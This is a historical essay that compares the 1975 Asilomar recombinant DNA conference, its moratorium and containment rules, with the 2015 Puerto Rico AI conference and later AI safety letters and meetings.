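# The 1975 Asilomar DNA Conference as a Model for the 2015 Puerto Rico AI Conference

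## What the 1975 Asilomar conference did

In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference center in Pacific Grove, California, and agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA research. They had suspended part of this research the summer before. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded the previous year, brought about 80 people to San Juan, Puerto Rico, to discuss the future of artificial intelligence. People compare the two meetings because at each one researchers discussed the dangers of their own field before the harm they feared had happened.

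Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. A researcher splices a gene into a small carrier molecule, called a vector, and puts it into a host cell, which copies the foreign gene along with its own. The vector may be a virus or a plasmid, a ring of DNA that bacteria carry apart from their chromosome. In the 1970s the usual host was K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli*. Other strains of this bacterium live in the human gut.

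### The halted experiment

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, worked with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters and had contaminated some early batches of polio vaccine. He wanted to use the virus to carry bacterial genes into animal cells. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned the reverse, putting SV40 genes into *E. coli* to copy and study them. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), Mertz described her plan in June 1971 at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. He worried that a gut bacterium carrying tumor-virus genes might escape and spread them through the human population.

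Berg saw no real danger at first, but he consulted colleagues and by the winter had shelved that part of the work. By then David Jackson, a postdoctoral fellow in his laboratory, had joined SV40 DNA to a bacterial plasmid in a test tube, making the first recombinant molecule from two unrelated species. Nobody in the laboratory put it into a living cell. When Mertz made more such molecules by an easier method in 1972, she sterilized them in an autoclave.

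Berg had also organized a less famous meeting at Asilomar, in January 1973, on the hazards of tumor viruses. The specialists there found no case of a known virus causing human cancer, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by the man who directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 1975 to 1981. Afterwards, Berg had his staff's blood tested. All of them had antibodies to SV40, a sign of exposure, though none had fallen ill.

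### The letter and the moratorium

Mertz's easier method used EcoRI, an enzyme that cuts DNA so that the loose ends stick to any other DNA cut the same way. In the spring of 1973, Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, used the enzyme to join two plasmids carrying resistance to different antibiotics, and *E. coli* copied the result. Boyer reported this in June at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampshire. Two listeners urged the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to put the hazards on the program. Attendees discussed the hazards for half an hour on the last morning, and a majority voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences.

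*Asilomar* (Baltimore, 2017), a set of lecture slides by one of the later organizers, reprints the letter. Singer and Söll conceded that nobody had yet established any hazard, but wrote that "prudence suggests that the potential hazard be seriously considered". They asked the Academy to set up a study committee.

The Academy gave the job to Berg, who met six colleagues for a single day at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974. By then Cohen, Boyer and John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had got bacteria to copy frog DNA, so animal genes were within reach as well. The committee published its report that July over eleven signatures. It called for a moratorium, an agreed temporary halt to a defined class of research, and asked scientists throughout the world to join it. Two types of experiment fell under the halt:

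- **Type 1:** building new self-copying plasmids that could bring antibiotic resistance or toxin production into bacterial strains that lacked them, or that combined resistances to clinically useful antibiotics in ways not already found in nature.
- **Type 2:** linking DNA from tumor viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA.

The experiment Berg had shelved three years earlier was of type 2. A repeat of the frog experiment was of neither type, and the signatories asked only that researchers weigh such work carefully. They also asked the director of the NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early in 1975. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

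No law required scientists to observe the moratorium, but Berg and Singer (1995) recalled in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that scientists everywhere did. Baltimore recalled the Soviet Union as the only exception. These are the organizers' recollections, and a secret violation would have been hard to detect. The moratorium had official backing in at least France, where the government's research agency applied it when reviewing grants in the summer of 1974.

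### Four days in February

Paul Berg chaired the organizing committee. Its other working members were David Baltimore of MIT, Richard Roblin of Harvard, Maxine Singer of the NIH and Sydney Brenner of the Medical Research Council in Cambridge, England. The National Academy of Sciences sponsored the conference, with money from the National Cancer Institute and the National Science Foundation. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* gives a total of 155 participants, of whom 83 came from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the press. The committee wanted people who were doing recombinant DNA research or considering it, along with experts who could help judge the hazards, and it sought no official delegations. Reporters could attend and tape the sessions on condition that they filed no stories until the conference ended.

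Baltimore opened the meeting on February 24 by narrowing its agenda. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) quotes him describing recombinant DNA as possibly "the most potent technology for biological warfare" and adding that the meeting was not designed to address that question. The working group on plasmids wanted the final statement to call for an international treaty against military use of altered microbes, but the organizers left that passage out. They also kept the genetic engineering of human beings off the agenda, and critics have faulted them for it since. Berg and Singer later explained that this omission was deliberate, because time was short and such applications seemed speculative and remote compared with the immediate question of public safety.

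Technical talks filled most of the first three days, but the quarrels were about the draft rules that the working groups had brought. On Tuesday the plasmid group presented a long classification of experiments. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of intestinal disease, asked its members to raise their hands if they had ever handled organisms capable of causing one. They sheepishly admitted that they had too little experience. James Watson, who had signed the call for the moratorium, now wanted to end it without the kind of restrictions the group proposed, and Singer asked him what had changed in six months.

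That afternoon Brenner led a session on biological containment. Until then, discussion had mostly been about physical containment, meaning cabinets, filters and sealed rooms. Brenner suggested building hosts and vectors that could not survive outside the laboratory. The idea was not entirely new, but it offered a way to restart blocked research. A group of virus specialists worked late into the night and had designed a safer vector on paper by morning.

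On Wednesday evening a panel of lawyers explained negligence, strict liability and workers' compensation to the scientists, and one said that the secretary of labor might have the final say over their research. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. The organizers spent the night writing a provisional statement, which each participant received on Thursday morning.

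Berg had until noon. In an early show of hands, participants overwhelmingly supported a sentence Brenner wanted to test: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Agreeing on the containment levels was much harder, and they were still arguing over definitions when the lunch bell rang. Berg then called for a vote on the whole document as a provisional statement. Cohen protested that he could not support something without seeing the wording. Witnesses counted four or five hands against. The known dissenters are Cohen, Watson, Joshua Lederberg and, by their own later accounts, Waclaw Szybalski and Philippe Kourilsky. Anderson explained in 1990 that he voted in favor because he had not had time to consider all the issues and so could not be completely negative.

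The organizers reported "nearly unanimous acceptance", which matches the vote count. But the participants voted on an amended draft, which the committee later rewrote in response to the votes and written comments. The committee also dropped a section that the participants had never discussed, and offered the Academy a separate outline of possible ways to monitor compliance. The participants agreed much more strongly on resuming work under containment than on the details.

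### How the containment scheme worked

The Academy approved the final text in May. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) started from two principles. Containment had to be part of the design of an experiment, and its strength had to match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Since the estimates were largely guesswork, protection would start high and change as knowledge improved. The statement described four levels of containment, each adding to the one below.

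| Level | Kind of experiment | Physical measures | Host and vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | Hazards open to accurate assessment and probably minimal | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, plugged or mechanical pipettes, prompt disinfection | No special requirement |
| Low risk | New types of organism, with no sign of greater harm or resistance to treatment | No pipetting by mouth, limited access, safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols | Existing ones, with safer ones as they appear |
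| Moderate risk | Some probability of an agent with significant potential for disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, cabinets for all transfers, filtered vacuum lines, negative air pressure | Appreciably impaired ability to multiply outside the laboratory |
| High risk | Potentially severe disease or disruption | Air locks, showers, changes of clothing, treatment of exhaust air and waste | Rigorously tested, with growth confined to the laboratory |

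The required level of containment depended largely on the source of the DNA. Experiments with bacteria that already exchange genes in nature needed only minimal precautions unless they posed a particular hazard. Combining DNA from bacteria that do not exchange genes required at least low-risk containment, and moderate- or high-risk containment if one of them caused disease. Researchers could put DNA from frogs and other cold-blooded animals into the safest available host in a low-risk laboratory. DNA from birds and mammals, especially primates, required moderate-risk containment and a weakened host because it was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people.

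The conference recommended deferring some experiments, including cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten liters of any culture whose recombinant DNA could make products harmful to people, animals or plants.

Berg's shelved experiment shows how the scheme worked in practice. The experiment was permissible because SV40 was not among the highly pathogenic agents, the plan involved no toxin gene, and a small laboratory culture would stay well under ten liters. Because the DNA came from an animal virus, the experiment needed a moderate-risk laboratory and a host and vector shown to have restricted growth outside the laboratory. Mertz would have had to work in gloves at a safety cabinet, in a room under negative pressure, with a crippled strain of *E. coli*. The strain was the obstacle, because in February 1975 researchers were still developing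 such strains and had to test them rigorously before relying on them. Singer (1977) recorded in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* that, nearly two years later, the NIH had certified one weakened strain for use with either of two plasmids, and one weakened virus vector.

The rules were less strict for researchers who purified a piece of SV40 DNA and showed that it lacked the region that turns cells cancerous. They could use existing vectors at the moderate level, and could move to a low-risk laboratory once safer vectors became available.

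### What gave the rules force

The statement was not binding. Berg and his fellow organizers asked individual scientists to use it as a guide until national bodies had their own codes. In the United States, the NIH advisory committee that the moratorium letter had asked for first met on February 28, 1975, the day after the conference ended, and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

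NIH (1976) did not announce permanent guidelines until June 23, 1976, when they took effect for its own laboratories, grantees and contractors. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, a notice in the Federal Register. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment for *E. coli*, EK1 to EK3, and specified one of each for every permitted *E. coli* experiment. They also expanded the list of forbidden work, which now covered making plant diseases more virulent, releasing recombinant organisms into the environment, and giving microbes a drug resistance they do not naturally acquire where this could compromise a useful drug.

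*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, explains that the guidelines were never law, but an agency could require anyone it funded to follow them. Other federal agencies adopted them, and most companies chose to comply although the guidelines did not bind them. Members of Congress introduced bills ranging from licenses for laboratories to a total moratorium. None of those introduced in 1977 and 1978 reached the floor of either house, though several states and towns passed their own ordinances. Compliance with the guidelines was imperfect, and Yi notes that a San Francisco team broke them in the race to clone the insulin gene.

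The Asilomar model is a sequence of five steps: a public warning by scientists, a moratorium, a meeting of experts, written safety rules, and adoption of those rules by the bodies that fund the research. It is a kind of self-governance, in which a field's practitioners make its rules, and in this case a public agency backed them.

### What became of the hazards

The fears of 1975 were mostly about accidents. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) lists gut bacteria that cause cancer, drug-resistant microbes and new plant diseases, among others. Evidence against the worst of these fears came fairly soon. At a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, specialists concluded that the idea that K-12 might turn into a dangerous gut pathogen was not a serious hazard. In December 1978 the NIH issued looser guidelines that included a procedure for amending them. It lowered the containment requirements twice in 1980,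 and in July 1981 it exempted work with K-12, the host in roughly 80 percent of all studies. Baltimore and a colleague wanted to go further and make the guidelines voluntary, but in February 1982 the advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

In 1995 Berg and Singer wrote that scientists had carried out "literally millions of experiments" without incident, that nobody had documented any hazard to public health, and that most recombinant DNA work was unregulated. Some of it had become a high-school exercise. They accepted that the colleagues who saw no risk in 1975 had been right, and Baltimore has called the guidelines too strict in retrospect. These admissions carry some weight because all three helped run the conference and had reason to defend its caution. Fredrickson thought it unfair to use the absence of disasters to criticize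 people who could not have known there would be none.

That safety record concerns accidents, not weapons. In June 1982, the NIH committee declined to add a ban on recombinant DNA weapons to its guidelines, reasoning that the 1972 international convention against biological weapons already covered them. The Soviet Union had joined that convention, but Cobb reports that it had begun a program to develop weapons with recombinant DNA before the Asilomar conference met, and that it later applied the technique successfully. According to Grace, Baltimore thinks natural organisms remain more promising as weapons than artificial ones.

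## How AI researchers came to cite Asilomar

Six years before the Puerto Rico conference, AI researchers held a meeting modeled on the biologists' one. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a panel on the long-term future of the field. He chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, and its members met at Asilomar in February 2009. Horvitz and Selman later sat on the organizing committee of the Puerto Rico conference, which makes them the clearest link between the 1975 and 2015 conferences.

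### The 2009 panel

The AAAI held its 2009 meeting at Asilomar to evoke the 1975 conference, according to a July 2009 New York Times report reprinted in the Deccan Herald. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* dates the meeting to February 21 and 22 (the newspaper report gives February 25) and lists 25 panel members. They met in private, whereas the biologists in 1975 had let reporters in.

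Horvitz (2014) recalled in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* that one group of panelists looked at near-term developments, another at speculative long-term outcomes and a third at law and ethics. The AAAI also asked the panel to consider whether the field needed guidelines for research and policies to constrain the behavior of autonomous systems, so written safety rules were a possible result. The newspaper report raises the idea of doing some research in a high-security laboratory, a form of physical containment much as the biologists understood it.

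The AI panel's members doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion, in which smart machines design still smarter ones. They worried more about lost jobs, criminals using AI, and robots that could kill without a human decision. The biologists had issued a public warning in 1974, but the AI panel suggested that researchers reassure the public by explaining how unlikely the radical outcomes were.

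Paul Berg, the chief organizer in 1975, said in the same newspaper report that scientists should engage the public before the two sides become entrenched, as they had over genetically modified food. Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon arrived at the meeting optimistic and left wanting to speak up, especially about the amount of personal data that companies and others were collecting. Outsiders were less impressed, and Gizmodo quoted the investor Chris Dixon as saying that the AI researchers he knew were "embarrassed by the lack of progress".

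### Selman and Russell in Puerto Rico

At least five people attended both the 2009 Asilomar meeting and the Puerto Rico conference. Selman, Mitchell, Margaret Boden, Tom Dietterich and David Parkes appear in both group photographs. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), which gives the program and the organizing committee, identifies Horvitz and Selman by their work on the AAAI panel but does not mention 1975. Most of the speakers posted their talks (Galef, *AI Conference*, 2015), and two sets of slides show how speakers used the 1975 precedent.

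In *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman described the 2009 meeting as "modeled after" the 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA. He recalled that the 2009 panel had seen no great urgency, and said that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machines were starting to see and hear. But they had no consensus on what to do about it, and he thought the 1975 meeting was a poor guide to that question. The biologists' experiments had posed immediate risks to researchers and the public, and containment and a ban on certain experiments had dealt with much of that risk.

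Selman thought AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones. Restricting the underlying technology would be much harder, since face recognition already existed and self-driving cars and trading systems need autonomy. He preferred to build safeguards into AI systems, either as provable limits on their behavior or as separate modules that monitor a running system.

This proposal is closer to the 1975 approach than Selman's contrast suggests, because the weakened bacteria that Sydney Brenner proposed were also a safeguard built into the source of the danger. But biologists could test whether a weakened strain survived outside its special conditions, while Selman listed verification, especially in new or unpredictable environments, as an open research problem.

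Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook, had not been on the 2009 panel. He gave one of the four overview talks on the first morning in Puerto Rico. In his slides, titled *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, he addressed a series of objections to working on AI risk, including "You can't control research". In response to that objection, he first cited the 1975 meeting and its self-imposed restrictions. He added a ban by the US Food and Drug Administration on modifying the human germline (changes that children would inherit), federal oversight of synthetic biology, and a culture of risk analysis among biologists.

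Russell cited the 1975 Asilomar conference as proof that a field can restrain itself, and nothing in his slides presents it as a plan for the meeting he was addressing. His evidence combined the restrictions on recombinant DNA, which began as self-governance, with the germline ban, which came from a regulator and concerned a subject that the 1975 organizers had kept off their agenda. To the next objection, that people worried about AI were Luddites, he replied that the goal was to let research continue and make safety an ordinary part of it, and he compared this to containment in nuclear fusion research.

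### What Russell and Tegmark said elsewhere

Russell had described the kind of meeting he wanted almost a year earlier. *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), a set of notes by the charity evaluator GiveWell, records his proposal for a retreat of one or two weeks where about a dozen researchers would create a technical framework for studying AI risk, which the field lacked. He expected that publishing the framework and getting some useful results would take a few more years, and that government science funders were unlikely to pay for such work before then. He briefly dismissed the 2009 panel, saying its main conclusion had been that the technology was too far off to matter yet.

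In the same conversation, Russell compared AI with biology and was more hopeful about AI. He argued that almost anyone can splice genes into bacteria in a rudimentary laboratory, whereas building a superintelligent system would take significant infrastructure and expertise even after researchers understood the design principles. Advanced AI would therefore be easier to police than engineered organisms. He named the restrictions on nuclear technology as a possible model for control, but only for "theorem-provers", systems that judge whether propositions are valid but make no decisions. He did not mention the 1975 conference, although comparing AI with gene splicing gave him an obvious opportunity to do so.

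Russell did not mention Asilomar in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015) either. The interview, which took place two months after Puerto Rico, introduces him as the man who drafted the 2015 open letter. He talked about research problems, such as how a machine might learn human values by observing what people do and whether anyone could prove that a system would never overwrite its original goals. None of his answers dealt with halting or containing experiments.

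In a 2015 essay for Edge, Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who led the Future of Life Institute, used the older example of fire, which people learned to make before they developed fire extinguishers and fire safety codes. He listed synthetic biology once, between nuclear energy and AI, among the powerful technologies that call for more foresight. He did not mention the biologists' moratorium or their conference.

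In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) says the goal of the Puerto Rico conference was to move the conversation "from worrying to working", by which he meant agreeing on research projects that people could start right away. He hoped that a consensus on the value of such research would encourage researchers to do it and perhaps persuade someone to fund it. He also wanted to bring hostile camps together. He told the reporter Raffi Khatchadourian that someone had advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fistfights (Khatchadourian, "The Doomsday Invention", *New Yorker*, November 2015).

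Russell and Tegmark are not known to have said, before or during the Puerto Rico conference, that they modeled it on the 1975 one. A confidentiality rule covered the discussions, so someone may well have drawn the parallel without it being reported. But Tegmark's account of the planning, which runs from brainstorming sessions at his house to a last-minute crisis over Elon Musk's donation, does not mention the 1975 meeting of biologists. Among the Puerto Rico slides, only Selman's directly trace an AI meeting to the 1975 conference, and that meeting took place in 2009.

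### Two lessons from the same history

Commentators made their own comparison within weeks. In *Will Humans Be Able to Control Computers That Are Smarter Than Us?*, published in Nautilus in February 2015, Brian Gallagher asked whether fear of AI might fade as fear of recombinant DNA had. He compared the technologies and did not mention the Puerto Rico conference. He recalled the biochemist Erwin Chargaff, who warned that the future would curse the gene splicers, and Liebe Cavalieri, who wanted the Nobel Committee to announce that it would never give an award for such work, though Berg won a Nobel Prize in 1980.

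Gallagher drew two conflicting lessons. He put the worriers "conclusively on the wrong side of history", but he also credited biologists with preventing the predicted doom by being extremely careful. If their care prevented a disaster, the worriers were right about the danger. Later evidence suggests they were wrong, at least about accidents with the usual laboratory strain. Gallagher's argument was stronger when he cited the lapses of 2014, when American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and H5N1 influenza and somebody found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a cardboard box. Those cases show that rules for known dangers can fail, but not whether the dangers feared in 1975 were real.

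The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, was less sure of the story. In June 2015, five months after the Puerto Rico meeting, it published a careful history of the 1975 conference by Katja Grace, who had attended the meeting. MIRI's accompanying *New report* (2015) explained that people sometimes cited the conference as a success for scientists who acted early, and that the institute wanted to check whether this was true.

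Khatchadourian instead compared Puerto Rico with the 2009 meeting. The 2009 meeting had ended in skepticism about the whole subject, he wrote, while Puerto Rico produced an open letter signed by many prominent researchers. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, had suddenly begun to work between the two meetings, and he thought this had changed the researchers' minds. His account agrees with what Selman told the conference. If he was right, the biologists' example explains little of the change.

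### Back to Asilomar in 2017

The Future of Life Institute held its next big AI conference at Asilomar itself, in January 2017. Horvitz, Selman, Russell and Tegmark were all on the scientific organizing committee. Conn (2017), in *Beneficial AI 2017*, and Tegmark, in his book, both introduced the event as a sequel to Puerto Rico, and neither mentioned 1975 when describing it. Still, anyone who knew the history would have recognized the allusion in the choice of venue, and this time the participants left with a written text.

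The AI researchers reached agreement through a slower process than the biologists had. Lucas Perry of the Future of Life Institute read the many reports on AI that governments, universities and professional bodies had recently issued, and collected the opinions in them. His colleagues condensed these into a list of principles and sent it to the participants for comment a month before the meeting. At Asilomar, small groups revised the principles they cared about most. The organizers then surveyed everyone on each version of each principle and kept only those that at least 90 percent supported, which eliminated some of Max Tegmark's own favorites.

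The result was the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, which over 1,500 people had signed by the end of the month, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER 2017). The procedure was fairer to the participants than Berg's hurried vote in 1975, but its 90 percent threshold favors statements that few people would dispute. The first principle is that AI research should aim at "beneficial intelligence". None of the 23 gives AI researchers practical instructions like those the containment levels gave biologists.

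### The pause letter and after

Up to this point AI researchers had left out the moratorium, the step for which 1975 is best known. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Developers did not adopt the halt, and their later systems went well beyond GPT-4, as *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes.

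Michael Rogers, who had covered the 1975 conference for Rolling Stone, likened the letter to the one that Berg's committee published in 1974 (Rogers 2023). He argued that the genome had turned out to be far more complicated than people expected, and that consciousness would too, so there would be time to work out how to proceed responsibly. He thought it was a good thing if scientists overrated their own powers and were too cautious as a result.

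The biologists' halt lasted about seven months, close to the six that the 2023 letter asked for. But the 1974 committee defined the forbidden experiments by the kind of DNA involved, so a researcher could tell at once whether a project fell under the halt. The 2023 letter set its limit at the power of an existing product, and power is harder to measure in a system that nobody has trained yet. Most members of Berg's committee also worked in the field and were giving up work of their own, and their colleagues observed the halt.

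AI researchers still looked to Asilomar after the pause failed. Cautious AI scientists wanted their own version of the 1975 guidelines, according to Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference*, published later in 2023. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute issued a shorter statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Russell signed it, but in The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* he denied that it was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Such a requirement is closer to the biologists' 1975 rules than to their moratorium, and it is consistent with what Russell told people in Puerto Rico who accused AI researchers of being Luddites.

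Some recent appeals to Asilomar are little more than slogans. In 2026 the Cambridge computer scientist Jon Crowcroft made the case on a single slide, *We need the Asilomar Conference for AI*, which likened AI to recombinant DNA as something "too dangerous to let loose". As remedies, he suggested the Butlerian Jihad (the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels) or perhaps more research.

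The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies brought more than 100 experts to Asilomar on April 8 and 9, 2026, to discuss AI in the nuclear and biological domains (CNS, 2026). They came from AI companies, national laboratories, foreign ministries and elsewhere. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) presented the outcome in June. The conference secretariat adopted the principles based on the discussions, whereas the biologists in 1975 had voted on their draft at the meeting. The 2026 discussions also covered biological weapons, which Baltimore had set aside when he opened the 1975 meeting.

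## How the Puerto Rico conference compared with Asilomar

The Puerto Rico conference, officially called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", began with a reception on Friday evening, January 2, 2015, and ended with lunch the following Monday. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) did not make the event public until it was over, according to *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a notice on the forum LessWrong.

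### The meeting in San Juan

An eleven-member scientific committee, which included Tegmark, Russell, Selman and Horvitz, organized the program. Four other members worked for Google: Peter Norvig, its director of research, and all three founders of DeepMind, the London AI company Google had bought a year earlier. The money and organizational support came from FLI, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who had co-founded both institutions.

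About 80 people attended the Puerto Rico conference, according to *2015*, FLI's review of its year (Conn, 2015). *The Future of AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2015), a booklet, has biographies of 77 participants. At least eleven worked for Google or DeepMind, including Google's general counsel. Academic AI researchers made up another large group, and about a dozen people came from small institutes devoted to the risks of advanced AI. The rest included economists, philosophers, investors, a former head of consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, and Vernor Vinge, the novelist who popularized the idea of a technological singularity. Nobody in the booklet represented a regulator or a public science funder.

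The program had five three-hour sessions, with more than two hours each afternoon for "free play" and small-group discussions on the beach. After Saturday morning's overview talks, the sessions covered:

- **Saturday afternoon:** how to share the economic gains from AI while limiting the damage to jobs.
- **Sunday morning:** whether and when anyone would build human-level AI, with Demis Hassabis of DeepMind among the speakers.
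- **Sunday afternoon:** whether an intelligence explosion was science or fiction, with talks by Selman, Tallinn, Elon Musk and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom.
- **Monday morning:** law and ethics, including liability, criminal uses of AI, and autonomous military and financial systems.

The organizers used self-driving cars to illustrate the liability problem. They wrote that if these cars halved the 32,000 annual road deaths in the United States, carmakers would get 16,000 lawsuits and no thanks for the lives saved.

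FLI said it wanted candid discussion, so it admitted no media and invoked the Chatham House Rule, which normally lets participants use what they hear as long as they do not reveal who said it. FLI's version was stricter and barred anyone from sharing a talk or statement without the speaker's permission. Because FLI later published the program and many of the slides, outsiders know much more about the prepared talks than about the arguments that followed them.

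### The open letter and the research priorities

Conn recalls that essentially everyone at the conference had signed the open letter by the end. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported the letter's release on January 11 with more than 70 signatories, and FLI has since counted 11,251. The signatories include Stephen Hawking, the geneticist George Church, and three pioneers of deep learning, Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. AI Magazine printed the text at the end of the year as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015), with ten names, five of them founders of AI companies.

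The letter is short and mild. In the version on the Future of Life Institute's website, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the signatories observe that AI is advancing steadily, mention the possible end of disease and poverty, and recommend more research on making AI robust and beneficial, explaining that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They describe no particular danger and do not propose halting or limiting experiments. The only forerunner they name is the AAAI panel of 2008–09. Tegmark complained in *Let's Get Prepared!* that within a day the media were nevertheless calling the letter "apocalyptic".

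With the letter came a longer list of research priorities, which Conn calls the key product of the conference. FLI repeated its main headings in a call for grant proposals, and GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) summarizes them. Four headings concerned computer science:

- **Verification:** proving that a system meets its formal specification.
- **Validity:** making sure that a system which meets its specification does nothing its builders would not want.
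- **Security:** preventing outsiders from manipulating the system.
- **Control:** keeping people able to direct or correct the system once it is running.

A self-driving car shows the difference between verification and validity. Engineers might verify that the car always brakes when its sensors report an obstacle. If it then brakes hard on a motorway for a drifting plastic bag, the specification was bad, which is a failure of validity. Other headings covered law, ethics and economics, including whether to ban some autonomous weapons and how a society with little employment could flourish.

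Of the research topics FLI proposed, control is the closest to what the biologists meant by containment. But in 1975 containment was a requirement, and a researcher who could not meet it was supposed to wait. Control was only a topic for study, so a laboratory could ignore it and carry on as before.

The letter was so mild that its many signatures are weak evidence of agreement about the danger. Research on losing control of advanced AI was one item among many, and GiveWell, which had sent staff to the conference, was unsure how many signatories meant to endorse it. GiveWell noted that mainstream computer scientists had paid the subject little attention before the letter. The biologists who voted in favor at Asilomar in 1975, by contrast, were accepting restrictions on their own laboratories.

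### Musk's gift and the grants

Musk gave FLI $10 million for research. CSER (2015) announced the gift on January 15 and reported that most of it would go to technical work on AI and the rest to fields such as economics, law and policy. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) quotes Musk's explanation that leading AI researchers were saying safety was important and that he agreed.

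Nearly 300 applicants responded to the call, and FLI announced 37 winning projects on July 1. Musk's gift supplied $6 million for this round. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker then closely tied to GiveWell, added $1,186,000 because good proposals would otherwise have gone unfunded, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). Kumar's announcement gives the planned total as about $7 million, while *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, a later FLI summary, reports that $6.5 million was awarded. FLI kept the other $4 million of Musk's gift for later work.

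The largest known award, for a joint Oxford and Cambridge center on AI policy, was more than a fifth of the total. Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* reports the sum as $1.5 million, while University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) reports £1 million for Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and CSER. Heather Roff, who had spoken in the law and ethics session, received $136,000 to study how people could keep meaningful control over AI weapons.

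Most of the other grants were small. Grace's forecasting project received $49,310, which, with an earlier grant, was enough to pay a part-time researcher until September 2016 (Grace 2015, *New funding for AI Impacts*). Russell, Dietterich and Rossi, who had all attended the conference in San Juan, also won grants.

### The two meetings side by side

| | Asilomar, 1975 | Puerto Rico, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
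| Convener and mandate | Committee under the National Academy of Sciences, after a public call for a meeting | FLI, on its own initiative |
| Participants | 155, mostly molecular biologists | About 80, from AI, economics, law, philosophy and business |
| Press | 21 present, with no stories until the end | Excluded |
| Pause in research | About seven months, for two types of experiment | None |
| Agenda | Accidental hazards of one technique | Jobs, law, military systems, human-level AI, intelligence explosion |
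| Written result | Containment rules and a list of deferred experiments | Open letter and research priorities |
| Enforcement | NIH grant conditions | None |
| Money | Public funds for the meeting | Private funds for the meeting, then $10 million for research |

Wired compared the two meetings in January 2015 and judged that Asilomar had produced a far more concrete result. Based on the documents alone, this is hard to dispute. The 1975 statement specified what kind of laboratory and host a biologist needed to clone DNA from a tumor virus, while the 2015 letter only called AI researchers' attention to some neglected problems. However, Wired was writing months before FLI awarded any grants, and the 37 projects FLI later funded are also a concrete result. They added research on safety but didn't change the rules for anyone else.

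The pause in research before Asilomar explains much of the difference between the two conferences. The biologists at Asilomar had stopped experiments that they wanted to resume, so they needed an answer by Thursday noon. The participants in San Juan had no paused research to resume. They could leave disagreements unresolved without delaying anyone's work, and they could all sign a text that did not restrict their projects.

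Writers on AI policy who cite Asilomar today usually emphasize features that the Puerto Rico conference lacked. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) praises the voluntary moratorium and the graded containment rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the ban on cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes as evidence that scientists may accept prohibitions. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) calls Puerto Rico "a landmark event", but for promoting safe and beneficial AI rather than for restricting research.

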